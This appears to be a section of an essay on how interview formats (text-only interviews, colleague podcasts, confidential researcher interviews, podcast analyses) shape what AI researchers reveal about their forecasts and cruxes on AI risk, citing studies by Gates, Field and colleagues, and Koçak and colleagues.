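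### Publishing the words without the voice

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for predicting early that much larger models would be much more capable, agreed to let Patel ask him about anything in an August 2024 interview on the condition that Patel publish only the text. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen explains that he wanted privacy partly because of past attacks on himself or his family. They talked in person for several hours, then rearranged some questions, cut padding and added links. Patel still wanted a video, so he re-enacted the conversation with his friend Chris Painter and replaced Painter with an avatar.

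The text clearly describes a crux. In the mid-2000s Branwen read the argument that good AI algorithms would appear once computers were powerful enough. He thought this was "magical thinking", because he believed algorithms required deep insight. But he watched models improve as they grew, and came to see GPT-3, a huge enlargement of an earlier model, as the crucial test. If the argument was wrong, GPT-3 should have been unimpressive, but it was very impressive, and he was convinced.

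The format probably deserves little credit for this, because Branwen had published an essay about scaling years before the interview. He also thinks the main benefit of anonymity is that people have to read him before they dismiss him, and he already had that benefit.

Text-first interviews appeal for the same reason as Wiblin's guest review, but the editing that removes the guest's fear also removes the evidence of hesitation. Readers can't tell whether Branwen answered a question immediately or after a long silence, or where the question originally came in the conversation. A host in the room can still react to hesitation, as Wiblin did when he stopped and asked Greenblatt, "Oh, no?", but readers can't check the host's judgement against a recording.

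*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, includes a few lines of the raw machine transcript as well as a version that an AI lightly edited for clarity. In one raw sentence, Greenblatt says "like" five times and starts to describe how good the future might be before rephrasing it. The edited sentence is much smoother, and readers probably lose little there, because filler words and restarts are ordinary habits of speech.

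But "from a long term perspective" also became "from a longtermist perspective", and longtermism is a moral view that gives great weight to the distant future. The raw transcript may be wrong here. If it isn't, the edit attributed to him a philosophical position he hadn't mentioned.

Branwen partly solves this by putting his later thoughts in square brackets in the version of the interview on his website, so readers can see what he added. (He had even more control over a second interview, which he gave in front of about a dozen people in November 2025 and then edited himself.) But readers still can't see what he and Patel cut or moved. An editor could mark those places and lose very little of the protection, because a note that a passage is missing doesn't reveal what was in it.

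### Colleagues who argue on their own show

Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, began by asking him for his P(doom). Greenblatt gave a 35% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and about 50% for anything going catastrophically wrong, including people using AI to seize power. He left out takeovers by AIs that turned out to be reasonable. The 35% is close to the 35 or 40% he gave Patel for a takeover by 2040, so he gave a colleague and a sceptic roughly the same answer.

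Shlegeris then asked how good the other 50% of futures would be. Greenblatt thought people would achieve only 10 or 20% of the possible value, even if they stayed in control and most of the world was as democratic as France. Someone who doubts that AI will take over has little reason to ask this question. But the answer affects what Greenblatt should work on, since improving those futures might do more good than slightly reducing the chance of a takeover.

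Shlegeris also described pressure to hold certain views. He thought some rationalists, members of the online community around LessWrong, treated worrying mainly about AI takeover as a kind of "purity test". He said his own uncertainty about how well the future would go did not come overwhelmingly from takeover, because people might also seize power or make terrible choices. If he is right about the purity test, guests from that community have a reason to overstate how much of their concern is about takeover.

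Colleagues who talk to each other may not question beliefs they share. Shlegeris and Greenblatt agreed that other universes exist and that we might be living in a simulation. When they wanted an opposing view, they described what they thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, believed. Shlegeris admitted he didn't totally understand Yudkowsky's argument, and Yudkowsky wasn't there to correct him.

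Colleagues can also disagree a great deal. In a four-hour Epoch AI episode, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued about when AI would push economic growth above 5% a year. Barnett expected this in about 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 or more. Barnett pointed out that Erdil kept shortening his forecasts and asked why he didn't just adopt Barnett's.

Erdil replied that AI's performance in mathematics and AI companies' revenue had both surprised him, but he saw no similar trend in agency, the ability to plan and get ordinary things done. His example was a puzzle in which one of 16 files contains a password, and if any file is empty, all the lower-numbered ones are too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the models he had in mind searched at random. Barnett also saw such failures, but thought developers might fix them within a few years.

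That is a good candidate for a double crux, because each man's forecast depended heavily on how hard agency would be to develop. It also helps that they worked for the same organisation, since an employer probably isn't telling colleagues what to say when they disagree this much in public.

### What researchers say in confidence

Researchers may speak more freely if nobody publishes their names. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, Gates's website about the project, 92 of them were found by randomly selecting submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. For the 11 interviews in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates cold-emailed and paid the participants, and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom.

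Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all the jobs people do now. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that this would happen, though many of them thought it would take more than 50 years. Gates also asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous because they won't do exactly what their designers intended. Of the 95 who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid and 58 said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both.

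Some may have changed their minds, and others may have accepted only part of the argument. A short quotation from one of these interviews could make an undecided person sound certain. The numbers are rough because one person did most of the classifying and nobody checked all of it.

Five or six months later, about half the participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. In the 2023 project, by contrast, eight weeks of discussion barely changed anyone's estimates. But only 41% of Gates's participants had heard of AI alignment, so most had no established position to defend, and Gates presented arguments to them as well as asking for their views.

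Of the 97 researchers, 83 agreed to let Gates share anonymised transcripts. The other 14 may have refused for various reasons, but some may have said things they didn't want strangers to read, even without their names attached.

In a more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Participants could skip questions and review their quotes before publication. The interviewer asked how they expected AI to speed up AI research, what could go wrong and what governments should do. After a prediction, he often asked almost directly for the crux: "what evidence or observations would change your mind?"

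Most participants could answer. One, who worked at a large technology company, said they might move towards expecting an intelligence explosion if models got better at judging research ideas, especially in fields whose papers weren't in the training data. This is close to question Q from the worked example. Another said AI research requires both choosing experiments and carrying them out. Fifteen participants made some version of this distinction, often expecting the choosing to be harder for AI.

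Field and colleagues also found that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Twenty of the 25 participants still named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Some participants talked about what people can say at work. One PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher, speaking as an outsider to universities, said academics can't discuss it for fear of losing funding. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged these discussions. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

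Academics may have an incentive to sound more sceptical than they are, and company researchers to sound more confident. The divide between them also appeared in confidential interviews, so playing to the public can't fully explain it. But people who have spent years where a view sounds foolish may avoid voicing it even when they won't be named, or may have stopped believing it.

### What confidentiality costs

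Confidential answers are much harder to check. Three signs of a crux depend on knowing who is speaking: whether the answer is new, whether the person repeats it elsewhere, and whether they change their conclusion when the evidence changes. Nobody could have noticed that Patel changed his mind in 2026 if he had given his earlier forecast anonymously.

Readers can't easily check the researchers' work either. In their summary, Field and colleagues write that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research AIs for internal use. In the results section, they report that half of the 20 who clearly addressed a similar question expected this. The difference may come from how the researchers classified mixed answers, but outsiders won't be able to find out, because the researchers promised to delete the transcripts when the project ended.

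Anonymity doesn't remove all the fear either. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey about reviews of conference papers, which are normally anonymous. About 35% of respondents feared being identified if the conference published their review, and about 45% did not. Senior researchers seemed no less afraid than junior ones. AI risk research is a smaller field, so a distinctive argument might easily reveal who made it.

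Confidentiality also doesn't help if the interviewer never asks the relevant question. In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and ethics researchers discussed their collaborations, the harms they saw and the value of research on people. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with safety experts, deliberately avoided the details of technical and philosophical arguments. Both approaches suit their purposes, but a researcher's crux is often one of those details.

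### How much of the disagreement is already public

Ordinary podcasts may contain more of the real disagreement than Patel feared. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to 2026. They used several language models to split guests' statements about AI into conclusions and premises, then compared optimists' claims with pessimists' to find those that couldn't both be true. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain when the others were resolved.

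About 40% of the roots of disagreement about existential risk concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts and 11% values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

This broadly matches what Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found, so listeners can learn roughly where the two sides disagree without eight weeks of private discussion. But they may not be able to learn any one guest's crux. Koçak and colleagues note that the reasons people give may differ from those that led them to their opinion. They also didn't ask the guests whether settling a root disagreement would change their conclusions.

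The guests also left out at least one premise that the argument needed for 76% of the conclusions, so the language models had to infer it. Guests stated about 95% of their forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims and more than 40% of their value judgements unstated. This suggests that hosts should spend less time asking for forecasts and more time asking what would cause the outcomes guests predict.

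None of these studies compares what the same AI researchers say in public and in private. Gates and Field interviewed people in confidence, and Koçak and colleagues studied published conversations, but the two studies covered different people and different questions. The Fed's transcripts, which are about interest rates, come closest to this comparison.

A fair test would be to ask the same researchers the same questions twice, once in confidence and once for a podcast, and have someone who doesn't know which interview is which count the conditions each researcher gives for changing their mind. Half of the researchers should do the confidential interview first, because people who have just defended a view in public may feel they have to stick to it in private.
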